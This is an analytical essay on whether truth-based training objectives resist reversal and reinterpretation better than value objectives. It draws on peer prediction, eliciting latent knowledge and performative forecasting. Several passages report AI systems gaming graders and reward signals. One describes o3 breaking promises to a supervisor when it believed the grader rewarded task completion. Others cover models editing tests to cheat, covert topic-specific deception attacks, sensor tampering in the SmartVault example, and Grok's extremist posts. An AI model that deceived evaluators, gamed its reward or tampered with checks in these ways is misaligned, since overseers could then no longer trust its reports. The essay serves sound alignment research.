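Paying for agreement alone would fail, because everyone could say "noisy" every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyses Dasgupta and Ghosh's (2013) better rule. Two diners each review several restaurants. Both earn 1 if they agree about a restaurant they both visited, and both lose 1 if one diner's report on a second restaurant matches the other's report on a third. The penalty cancels the reward for agreement that comes from habit.

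Suppose the diners agree that 40% of restaurants are noisy and 30% are quiet, using numbers from an example by Shnayder and colleagues. They disagree about the other 30%, and each diner finds half of those noisy, so each finds 55% of restaurants noisy overall.

| Strategies | Agreement, same restaurant | Agreement, different restaurants | Average pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both tell the truth | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
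| Both always say "noisy" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One tells the truth, one swaps the labels | 30% | 49.5% | −0.195 |
| Both swap the labels | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |

The rule penalizes a diner who is lazy or who alone swaps the labels "quiet" and "noisy". But if both diners swap the labels, they agree exactly as often as honest diners do and earn the same.

Shnayder and colleagues call a payment rule strongly truthful if honesty by both people pays more than any other combination of strategies, except that a relabelling may pay the same. In a relabelling, both people rename the answers in the same one-to-one way. With two possible answers, the only relabelling apart from honesty is swapping the two.

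*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no payment rule can remove this exception if its designer knows nothing about how common each answer is. Suppose 55% of restaurants in one town seem noisy and diners tell the truth, while in a second town, the mirror image of the first, 55% seem quiet and diners swap the labels. The organiser receives the same pattern of reports from both towns, so it pays both the same amount. By the same reasoning, swapping in the first town pays the same as honesty in the second. If honesty paid more than swapping in the first town, it would have to pay less than swapping in the second. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) match for a similar reason, because a second reversal hides the first.

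More sophisticated rules also fail to detect relabelling. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying people by mutual information, a measure of how much one person's reports reveal about another's. Random or careless answers reduce mutual information, but swapping the labels leaves it unchanged because no information is lost.

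The exception also applies to the data that developers use to teach language models what people prefer. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for comparisons between pairs of items. Somebody who prefers A to B should expect other people to prefer a third item C to B, and to prefer A to C. The rule therefore asks one other person to compare C with B, and another to compare C with A. If each report is 1 when the first item wins and −1 when it loses, the payment for a report s is

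s × (report on C against B) − s × (report on C against A)

Reversing every report changes the sign of both numbers in each product, so the payment stays the same. Contributors would earn as much for a dataset with every preference label swapped as for an honest one.

Shnayder and colleagues consider relabelling unlikely in practice, because people would have to coordinate and would gain nothing over honesty. That is reasonable for diners, since anyone who swaps labels alone loses money. It is less reassuring for language models, because thousands of copies of a model share the same weights. A training error that reverses one copy's answers therefore reverses them all without any coordination.

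### What advance knowledge adds

An organiser who knows how common each answer should be can sometimes break the tie. The original version of peer prediction (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) relies on this prior knowledge. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) illustrates it with a restaurant that satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every figure in that range equally likely. A satisfied customer should expect 62% of the others to be satisfied, and a dissatisfied customer should expect 57%. The organiser converts each customer's report into the matching forecast and uses the Brier score to score it against another customer's report. If the others report honestly, a customer gets the highest expected score by reporting honestly too.

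Now suppose that all the other customers swap their labels. A dissatisfied customer then expects 43% of them to report satisfaction. Reporting "dissatisfied" gives a forecast of 57%, which is closer to 43% than the 62% for "satisfied", so this customer earns more by telling the truth. The swap is unstable because it leaves fewer than half of customers reporting satisfaction, while both forecasts are above half.

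That doesn't guarantee honesty, because customers could still settle on always reporting "dissatisfied". To prevent this, Kong and colleagues adjust the scoring rule and fine a customer whenever all the others give the same answer. With enough customers (30 in one of their examples), honest reporting then earns them strictly more than any other stable pattern.

The method works only if one answer is more common than the other. If the organiser expected exactly half of all customers to be satisfied, swapped reports would look just like honest ones. To tell them apart, the organiser needs a prior about the whole population but need not know whether any particular customer enjoyed the meal. An organiser whose prior reversed the true proportions of satisfied and dissatisfied customers would pay the most for swapped reports.

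### Bayesian truth serum and sycophancy

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, is for organisers who don't know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer k earns

log(x / y)

where x is the share of respondents who gave answer k and y is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. For example, if 60% say "yes" after everyone predicted 50%, a "yes" earns 0.18 and a "no" loses 0.22. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Somebody who holds an opinion expects it to be more common than the average respondent predicts, and so expects to profit by stating it.

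*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this payment as a reward to train a three-billion-parameter language model to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to change its answer to suit the user. The model generated 64 responses to each true-or-false question, which came with a user's opinion. Each response included an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". The responses to a question were treated as if they came from a group of respondents, so training needed no correct answers.

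On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers had similar results, but this method used considerably more computing power. Its improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the reward for predictions.

Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is the same whether the model always states what it believes or always states the opposite. They attribute the model's honesty to its starting point, since it already told the truth most of the time and any mixture of honest and reversed answers earns less than either extreme.

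The two diners show how this works. If each independently swaps a share e of their reports, their average pay is

0.195 × (1 − 2e)²

This is 0.195 when e is 0 or 1, and zero when e is one half. Honesty gets the highest reward if the other diner swaps less than half the time, and swapping does if the other diner swaps more than half the time. A reward of this kind would therefore reinforce whichever the model already does more often. It would push a model that reverses 30% of its answers towards honesty, and one that reverses 70% towards reversing them all.

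The measure of sycophancy would not reveal the reversal either. A model that always states the opposite of its belief can give the same answer with and without a user's opinion, so its answers would look consistent. Its accuracy would fall sharply, but measuring accuracy requires known correct answers. Contrast-consistent search needed some correct answers for the same reason.

### One fact, or one moral judgement

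The first premise in the case for epistemic objectives was that external facts fix their direction, while nothing comparable corrects a reversed set of values. The claim about facts is right for a global reversal. If the diners either always tell the truth or always swap, what they say about one restaurant known to be noisy shows which they do.

But a single agreed judgement is also enough to rule out a global reversal of values. Suppose Ana touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away. Under the negative pair, she wants to burn herself and keeps failing. Anyone who accepts that she would rather not be burned can reject that pair. The same judgement settles the question of tea, because the minus sign applies to her entire reward function.

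Any advantage for epistemic objectives must therefore come from the supply and quality of their anchors. Suppose a system follows its objective, intended or reversed, on 90% of questions. Passing a test with a reliable anchor multiplies the odds that the objective points in the intended direction by 9, and three passes multiply them by 729. If the anchors are right only 60% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, and reaching the same confidence typically takes about 130 tests. That estimate holds only if the anchors' errors are independent, and a prejudice that everyone shares would make many anchors wrong in the same way.

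Some facts can be collected in enormous numbers with almost no effort. A computer can generate and check a million sums in about a second, and weather forecasts can be checked against new results every day. The first few moral anchors take just as little effort, since nobody needs equipment to know that it is wrong to burn a child. But undisputed moral cases run out sooner, and they are mostly easy ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice in an economic puzzle. They also cite a study in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

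Some questions also lack a factual anchor. Nobody can yet check what a reform will do in thirty years, and we may never be able to check what a defendant was thinking. For many other questions, the only anchor is a person's verdict, which may be wrong. Checking answers against known facts also tests truthfulness more directly than honesty, because a system that answers wrongly may be mistaken rather than dishonest. Epistemic objectives therefore have a large advantage in arithmetic and weather forecasting, but a much smaller one where the answers depend on human judgement.

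### Reversals that cover only some topics

One anchor was enough in these examples because the same sign applied to every topic. A system could instead be honest about every topic except one. With 20 topics, each either honest or reversed, there are more than a million possible patterns, and an anchor on one topic gives no information about the other 19 unless their signs are linked. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2026) found in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* that models can be made to deceive on chosen topics while staying accurate on others.

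Random testing can detect a reversal only if it includes some of the reversed questions. If a system reverses its answers to 1% of all questions, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing them all, and 300 tests have a 5% chance. However, an auditor can test only questions whose answers are known. If the reversal is limited to questions that nobody can check, no number of tests will find it. Similarly, a system could pass every test based on agreed moral judgements and still have its values reversed on disputed ones.

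Peer prediction can reward a selective reversal. Suppose half the restaurants are Italian and both diners swap their labels only for those. They still agree on 70% of the restaurants they share, but each now says "noisy" for half of all restaurants. Their reports on different restaurants therefore match 50% of the time instead of 50.5%, which raises their average pay from 0.195 to 0.2. The guarantee Shnayder and colleagues prove does not cover this case because it assumes the diners cannot tell one restaurant from another in advance.

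Shnayder and colleagues also discuss a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth. This works against selective reversal as long as the system cannot predict which reports will be checked. Epistemic objectives have an advantage here because an auditor can often get a new factual anchor by ordering a laboratory test, sending an inspector or waiting for the date of a forecast. On a disputed moral question, the auditor can pay for more opinions, but they may still disagree. Checking also takes time. If an inspector tests one in every hundred of a system's answers about the safety of dams, and the system has reversed all of them, it will give out an average of 99 false answers before the first test.

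## When "true" comes to mean something else

Questions with known answers can distinguish an honest system from one that reverses everything. They are much less useful for detecting a system that says whatever its examiner would believe, because that system and an honest one give the same answer to every question the examiner gets right. The fourth premise in the case for epistemic objectives is that "true" leaves less room for this kind of reinterpretation than "good" does. That may be correct about the words, but training shows a system only which answers earned a reward, and more than one rule can fit those answers.

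### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building's machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a person.

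Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. The predictor can predict the video correctly after tampering only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering, so the information exists inside the system. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

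The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the room into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports it.
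- A human simulator takes the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

When tampering is too subtle for a person to spot, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is on the pedestal.

In one way this is worse than a full reversal, which a reader can undo by flipping the forecast. The simulator's answers depend only on the video and the actions, which the owner already has, so no relabelling of those answers will reveal where the diamond is.

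This failure is also harder to detect. In the earlier example of a possibly reversed system, each test it passed multiplied the odds in favour of the intended direction by 9. Here, easy questions leave the odds unchanged, because both reporters are certain to pass. More cameras would make some hard questions easy, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would work against a system that can make sufficiently sophisticated plans.

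If people mislabel any of the training scenes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces the labelers' mistakes. With perfect labels, Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor already models the room, but they do not think it is obvious which of the two would result.

### What the theorems prove

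Friedl and colleagues formalize this problem by representing the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. The agent's answer and its reward have separate nodes. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it directly, and their feedback cannot depend directly on such a variable.

An answer counts as honest if it is the value to which the agent assigns the highest probability. This definition covers the agent's best guess but not its confidence. An agent that assigns 40% to sun, 35% to rain and 25% to fog is honest if it answers "sun", even though it assigns a 60% probability to that answer being wrong.

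Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. They use two football referees to illustrate what can go wrong. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and when they get an offside call wrong, so does he. The other has perfect linesmen but thinks they took bribes, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest, but the first lacks information and the second has a false picture of the world.

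The theorem rules out both faults by requiring that the agent's observations settle the answer and that the agent performs close to the best possible level however the environment changes. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that the further an agent's reward falls short of the maximum, the larger the errors in its probabilities can be. If the shortfall is small enough to keep those errors below one half, the agent gives the true answer more than half the probability, so its best guess is correct. Rewarding such an agent for true answers is therefore the same as rewarding it for honest ones.

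In Theorem 5.1, the evaluator is fallible, and the agent now earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, on some question, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from the answer it expects the evaluator to give. In that case, every fully capable agent gives the evaluator's answer, which is dishonest.

Suppose the engineer who labels code misses a certain timing fault nine times out of ten. When the agent knows that a piece of code has this fault, the answer "correct" earns 0.9 on average and "incorrect" earns 0.1. If the engineer instead mislabelled one piece of code in ten at random, "incorrect" would earn 0.9. As with flipped labels, the wrong answer earns more once the error rate passes one half, but here that threshold applies separately to each kind of question the agent can recognise. The theorem still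 applies if only one piece of code in a hundred has the fault, even though the engineer is then right about 99% of the time overall.

The same example shows a limit of the theorem. Honest labelling would lower the agent's reward by only 0.8 percentage points, and a real system might never learn to gain that difference. The theorem guarantees dishonesty only in agents that do gain it.

In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training questions but errs somewhere outside them. During training, the policies that best match the truth are also the ones that best match the evaluator. A training method that does not favor one fully capable agent over another may therefore produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator.

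This theorem shows that grading behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show how large the risk of dishonesty is. It also does not cover methods that favour one kind of agent for reasons other than its behaviour, such as examining its internal calculations. Even ordinary training starts from a particular model and reaches some solutions more easily than others.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the best policy changes when the probabilities in the environment change, and that the agent's answer doesn't influence anything else that affects its reward. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent perceives its observations correctly, and that it and the developers divide the world into the same variables. Assuming shared variables sets aside much of the SmartVault problem, where the predictor may use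 concepts that people don't have.

### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

Friedl and colleagues explain in an appendix why strictly proper scoring rules do not solve the problem. A scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for a forecaster who already wants a high score. Eliciting latent knowledge is about giving a system its goal in the first place, and the system has to stay honest when nobody is scoring its answers, as when a customer asks a chatbot a question. A scoring rule also needs the true outcome, which the developers lack for a latent variable, and it scores a full set of probabilities, whereas a chatbot usually makes a plain assertion.

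In the appendix, Friedl and colleagues add that no such rule exists for eliciting the single most probable value, citing a 2014 proof by Heinrich. That proof concerns continuous quantities. If there are finitely many possible answers, a rule that gives one point for a correct answer does elicit the most probable one, and they use a reward of this kind elsewhere in the paper.

Even a forecast that developers can score against outcomes leaves some room for reinterpretation, because the score depends on how those outcomes are recorded. Friedl and colleagues imagine a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable system would learn to discount the gauge if it were scored against a different station, but if it were scored against the jammed gauge, it would do best by forecasting "no wind" even in a gale. For that system, "what the weather will be" would come to mean "what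 the gauge will show", though a second gauge would be enough to expose the difference.

### "Good" and "approved of"

Value objectives have the same weakness. A system rewarded when people judge its behaviour good may learn to do whatever they approve of, including things they would condemn if they knew more. The lemma behind Theorem 5.2 applies to any objective, whether or not it concerns truth, that has the same best policies in training as a substantially different objective. The theorem therefore gives epistemic objectives no advantage over value objectives.

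Any advantage honesty objectives have over value objectives has to come from having more facts to check answers against. Somebody can open the case tomorrow and see whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues stress that they want answers to straightforward questions about the outside world. But if the owner approves a plan that locks a burglar in the vault for a week, opening the case will not show whether the approval was a mistake.

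On the other hand, some value objectives leave no gap between labelers' opinions and the target for a model to exploit. When OpenAI asked labelers to pick the most cheerful continuation, their opinion was more or less the target, so a model that learned "what labelers find cheerful" had made no important mistake.

A change in what "true" means can also change what "good" means. The vault's owner approves of the tampering because the video shows a diamond. An honest reporter would correct that approval. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to narrow factual questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal, even for a very powerful system. But knowing what the owner approves of doesn't help anyone find the diamond. This supports working on truthfulness first, though it doesn't make truthfulness easier to achieve.

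### A summariser that learned to copy

The change in meaning can be mild, as with the GPT-2 summariser that learned to copy sentences from its source. OpenAI trained this model on 60,000 comparisons by labelers and compared it with the untrained model, a model trained on human-written summaries, and one trained on both summaries and comparisons.

| Model | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
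| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Learned from human summaries | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The model copied the start of a news article 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with an uninformative preamble, so it did more than repeat opening lines.

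This happened partly because labelers habitually checked for copied sentences. OpenAI's other explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, so training reinforced the copying the original model already did occasionally.

This is modest evidence for the fourth premise. The labelers were judging both the accuracy and the quality of summaries. Their shortcut preserved accuracy because a sentence copied from an article usually agrees with the article. But it lost some quality, since the researchers found that human-written summaries conveyed the main message better. The shortcut would also fail to preserve accuracy if the article quoted a false rumour and the model copied the rumour without the sentence that debunks it.

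### Honest when the grader rewards honesty

More recent models can take into account who is grading them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, so the study had to distinguish the two.

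Simply telling a model what the grader wants can lead it to favour the grader over the user. In one example from the summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But models often recognise such a set-up as a test, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through further training on invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In the main experiments, about 4,600 documents described each party's preferences without showing how any AI system responded.

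They always trained two copies of a model. In one, the grader prefers some feature f and a rival authority prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, rival prefers not-f) − rate of f (grader prefers not-f, rival prefers f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the rival's. The rival is there because a model told only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please users.

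For the test of honesty, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

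| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one did. An examiner who made it obvious that honesty counted would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. When the late version believed the opposite, it broke the promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, although those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, gave similar results.

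The same trend appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over four versions of o3, the model's average tendency to side with the grader grew across 14 sets of tasks, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. In one, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. They also trained three models to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed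 the model trained to please users slightly favoring the grader.

The evidence about training comes from a single run of an older model, and mostly from short programming tasks. The added documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, but found that this did not adequately explain the trend. There are signs of similar behaviour in newer systems. The researchers cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

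Honesty had no special protection, which matters for the fourth premise. The late version of o3 adjusted its honesty to what it supposed the grader preferred, just as it adjusted its quotation marks. The study did not test a value such as kindness, so it cannot show whether honesty is more or less robust than such values.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The first two theorems assume that an agent's answer does not change anything else that affects its reward. A public forecast can break this assumption by influencing the outcome it predicts. Researchers call such predictions performative, and even a strictly proper score can reward something other than honesty when it is applied to them.

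Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money. If the system reports probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A report is honest if f(p) = p, so that it is still right after people have read it. There are three such reports: 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score has the same two terms as before, with f(p) in place of the belief q:

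−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p))

The second term now depends on the report, and it is closest to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. The forecaster can therefore gain by making the event easier to predict. Working through the formula gives these scores:

| Report | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.1% | −0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
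| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The report that scores best is 100%. It is dishonest, because the forecaster knows that the bank has a 5.4% chance of avoiding a run. It is also disastrous, because a report of 10% would have left the bank a 90% chance. The intended score, with no flipped sign or swapped label, has produced a forecaster that causes bank runs, the sort of harm attributed to reversed goals in the third premise. Even a forecaster restricted to honest reports would score the same for 10% and 90%, so it would have no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank.

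Bank runs are one example of a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails in some situation of this kind, even when there is only one honest report. They also show that, if the relation between reports and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, a report strictly between the extremes is almost never both honest and optimal. The errors shrink as the forecast's influence shrinks, so they can be small. A weather forecaster has little to gain from misreporting, while an adviser to a central bank might gain a lot.

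### Ways to remove the incentive

Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the best report arbitrarily close to honest, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these scores penalize an error near some probabilities vastly more than the same error near others. For questions with three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the best report arbitrarily close to honest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

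Another remedy is to change the training so that each round treats the outcome probabilities produced by the previous forecast as fixed and adjusts the report to match them. For the bank, a starting report of 50% moves to 47.6% in the next round and eventually settles at 10%. A starting report of 70% rises to 71.8% and settles at 90%. Both final reports are honest, and training has not selected either for being easy to predict. But what happens to the bank now depends on where training started.

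A third approach is to predict what will happen under each possible response to the forecast, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures for several levels of emissions. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, a correct forecast always exists. However, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that ordinary scores can still reward lying about the options that nobody will choose.

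Their numbers fit a clinic choosing between two drugs. The first cures 50% of patients and the second cures 25%, and the clinic uses whichever has the better forecast. If the forecasts are honest, the clinic uses the first drug and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first drug cures only 20%, the clinic uses the second, and the expected score improves to about −0.19. Half as many patients recover, and the false claim is never tested because no patient takes the first drug.

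Boeken and colleagues discuss several repairs:

- Pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. This works if the best option is clearly better than the rest, but it makes the epistemic objective partly a value objective. A sign flip could then lead the forecaster to recommend the worse drug.
- Remove the advantage of easy predictions. If a share s of n patients recover and the forecast was p, the penalty for that drug is (s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1). On average this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true cure rate, however unpredictable individual patients are. It needs at least two patients on each drug.
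- Choose at random some of the time, and give more weight to results from rarely chosen options. Every forecast then has some chance of being tested, at the price of giving some patients the worse drug.
- Let several forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. Boeken and colleagues credit this idea to Hudson.

A more ambitious proposal is to build a system that has no goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes such a design, called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. A system that really had no preference about outcomes would not choose a forecast because it made a bank run easier to predict.

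But this does not settle what the system's answers mean. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. If Scientist AI's training relies on people's judgments about things they cannot observe, "the best explanation" could still come to mean "the explanation that the evaluator would accept".

### Grok and political incorrectness

Instructions can also change the meaning of "truth". Elon Musk's company xAI had long described Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, as a truth-seeking system. xAI then added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. A few days later, in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as NPR and other news organisations reported.

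In its own account, published on 12 July, xAI said that a software update had brought back a set of old instructions for about 16 hours. One of them called Grok truth-seeking, but after testing the instructions, xAI blamed three others. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, they made Grok echo extremist posts in the same conversation. This account mainly supports a different explanation from "true" having come to mean "offensive to polite opinion".

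xAI had an interest in defending its truth-seeking brand, and it did not publish detailed results of those tests. Its explanation still fits the posts better. Praise for Hitler is not a well-substantiated claim under any ordinary reading of the phrase, so Grok was ignoring the epistemic part of its instructions, not following it too literally. The instruction about offending people may have encouraged it to treat offensiveness as a sign of candour, but nobody has separated that effect from the instructions about tone and engagement. The name "MechaHitler" also suggests that Grok had taken on a character, and a character can lie without misunderstanding the word "true".

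## What becomes of honesty when a model's character is inverted

A language model's character can change without a bug that flips a sign or bad records that flip labels. When that happens, the model might become dishonest too, or it might stay honest and reveal the change. Writers on AI safety debated this on theoretical grounds in 2023. Since 2025, researchers have been able to deliberately produce models with bad characters and question them.

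### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), an essay on LessWrong, claims that after a language model is trained to have some good property, it becomes easier to draw out the exact opposite. The name comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is the spiteful double of the good-natured hero Luigi. The essay treats a model as a simulator of characters. The model gives some weight to every character who might have produced the text so far, and adjusts the weights as more text arrives. A chatbot described as honest is therefore a mixture of honest characters and characters who only seem honest.

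The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Rules turn up where people break them. If a forum forbids talk of pink elephants, somebody has probably been talking about them. A prompt which insists that a character never lies also makes it likelier that the text is a story in which the character does.
2. Traits are complicated, but their directions are simple. A model needs a lot of training to learn what deceit is. Once it has the concept, a single bit can say whether a character is deceitful or the reverse.
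3. Stories pair heroes with their opposites. Anyone who meets the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can guess that somebody like Cruella de Vil is on the way.
4. A deceiver can act honestly, but an honest character cannot act deceptively. One lie rules out the honest character for good, while a true answer rules out nobody, because the liar might have given it too.
5. A long conversation therefore tends to end with the bad character in charge, and stays there. Nardo offered this step as a conjecture.

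The evidence for the last step was that Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude or hostile in some conversations in early 2023, and Nardo knew of no case in which it turned polite again. Nardo also argued that human feedback cannot remove the hidden characters, because a good enough deceiver gives the answers that raters want.

The first three premises apply to any trait. Kindness, like honesty, has an opposite that takes one bit to specify. The fourth is specific to honesty, and it would make honesty the weak point of the whole character. A cruel character can pass for kind only by deceiving people, because an honest one would soon reveal its cruelty. So dishonesty lets the other inversions stay hidden, and asking a model about its values is useful only if the model is still honest.

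Later experiments can also test the second premise. If the opposite character is easy to reach because its description is short, honesty and kindness should usually flip together, since "reverse every trait" is a shorter instruction than "reverse this trait and leave the others alone". With 32 traits, specifying which one to reverse takes five extra bits.

### Objections to the argument

Commenters found a gap in the fifth premise. Suppose the honest character always tells the truth, the liar does so half the time, and the model starts with even odds between them. Each true line then doubles the odds in favour of the honest character. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that a lie ever appears never exceeds 50%, the weight the liar had at the start.

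Other commenters replied that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it uses only the last ten lines, the liar's weight never falls below 1 in 1,025. The next line always has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a lie, so a lie must come eventually. Nardo conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable", partly because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

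The strength of the reply depends heavily on how often the liar lies. After a hundred true lines, the same liar's weight falls to about one in 10³⁰, which is too small for "eventually" to mean anything in practice. But a liar who lies only once in a hundred lines still has 27% of the weight at that point. The argument is therefore weak as a prediction about ordinary conversations, but stronger as a warning about careful deceivers who rarely lie.

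Another commenter asked how training on human feedback could strengthen a character that never appears during training, since training reinforces only what the model actually does. Somebody suggested that part of the network might respond well to an internal signal that is always positive in training, and respond in the opposite way if the signal turns negative. Training would strengthen the good response and might also strengthen the bad one. As partial support, the person who suggested this reported that a system trained on a simple balancing task became incompetent when one of its inputs moved far from its usual value. Someone replied that incompetence is not the opposite of competence.

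Readers also pointed out that villains reform in plenty of stories, and that ChatGPT seemed to have become harder to corrupt with more training. The Bing conversations were a handful of striking examples from one product. Nobody in the discussion ran a blind comparison of many models before and after training.

A formal version came later. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a model's output as a blend of components:

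P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is a possible output and the weights β add up to 1. Suppose training raises the weight of an honest component by δ, while a constraint such as a KL penalty limits the change in the overall output to ε. If the honest component alone would change the output by more than ε, something else must cancel the excess. If only one component opposes honesty, and the components that favour it keep their weight, the opposing component must gain weight.

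The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on its condition, which requires the components to become more honest while keeping most of that added honesty out of the output. Developers usually want the output to become more honest, and if the constraint leaves room for that, the theorem doesn't imply a Waluigi effect. Lee and colleagues add that their components need not match any identifiable persona inside a real model. The theorem therefore shows that a Waluigi effect is possible under a tight constraint, but not whether real models have one.

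### Emergent misalignment

The best experimental evidence on inverted characters comes from a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

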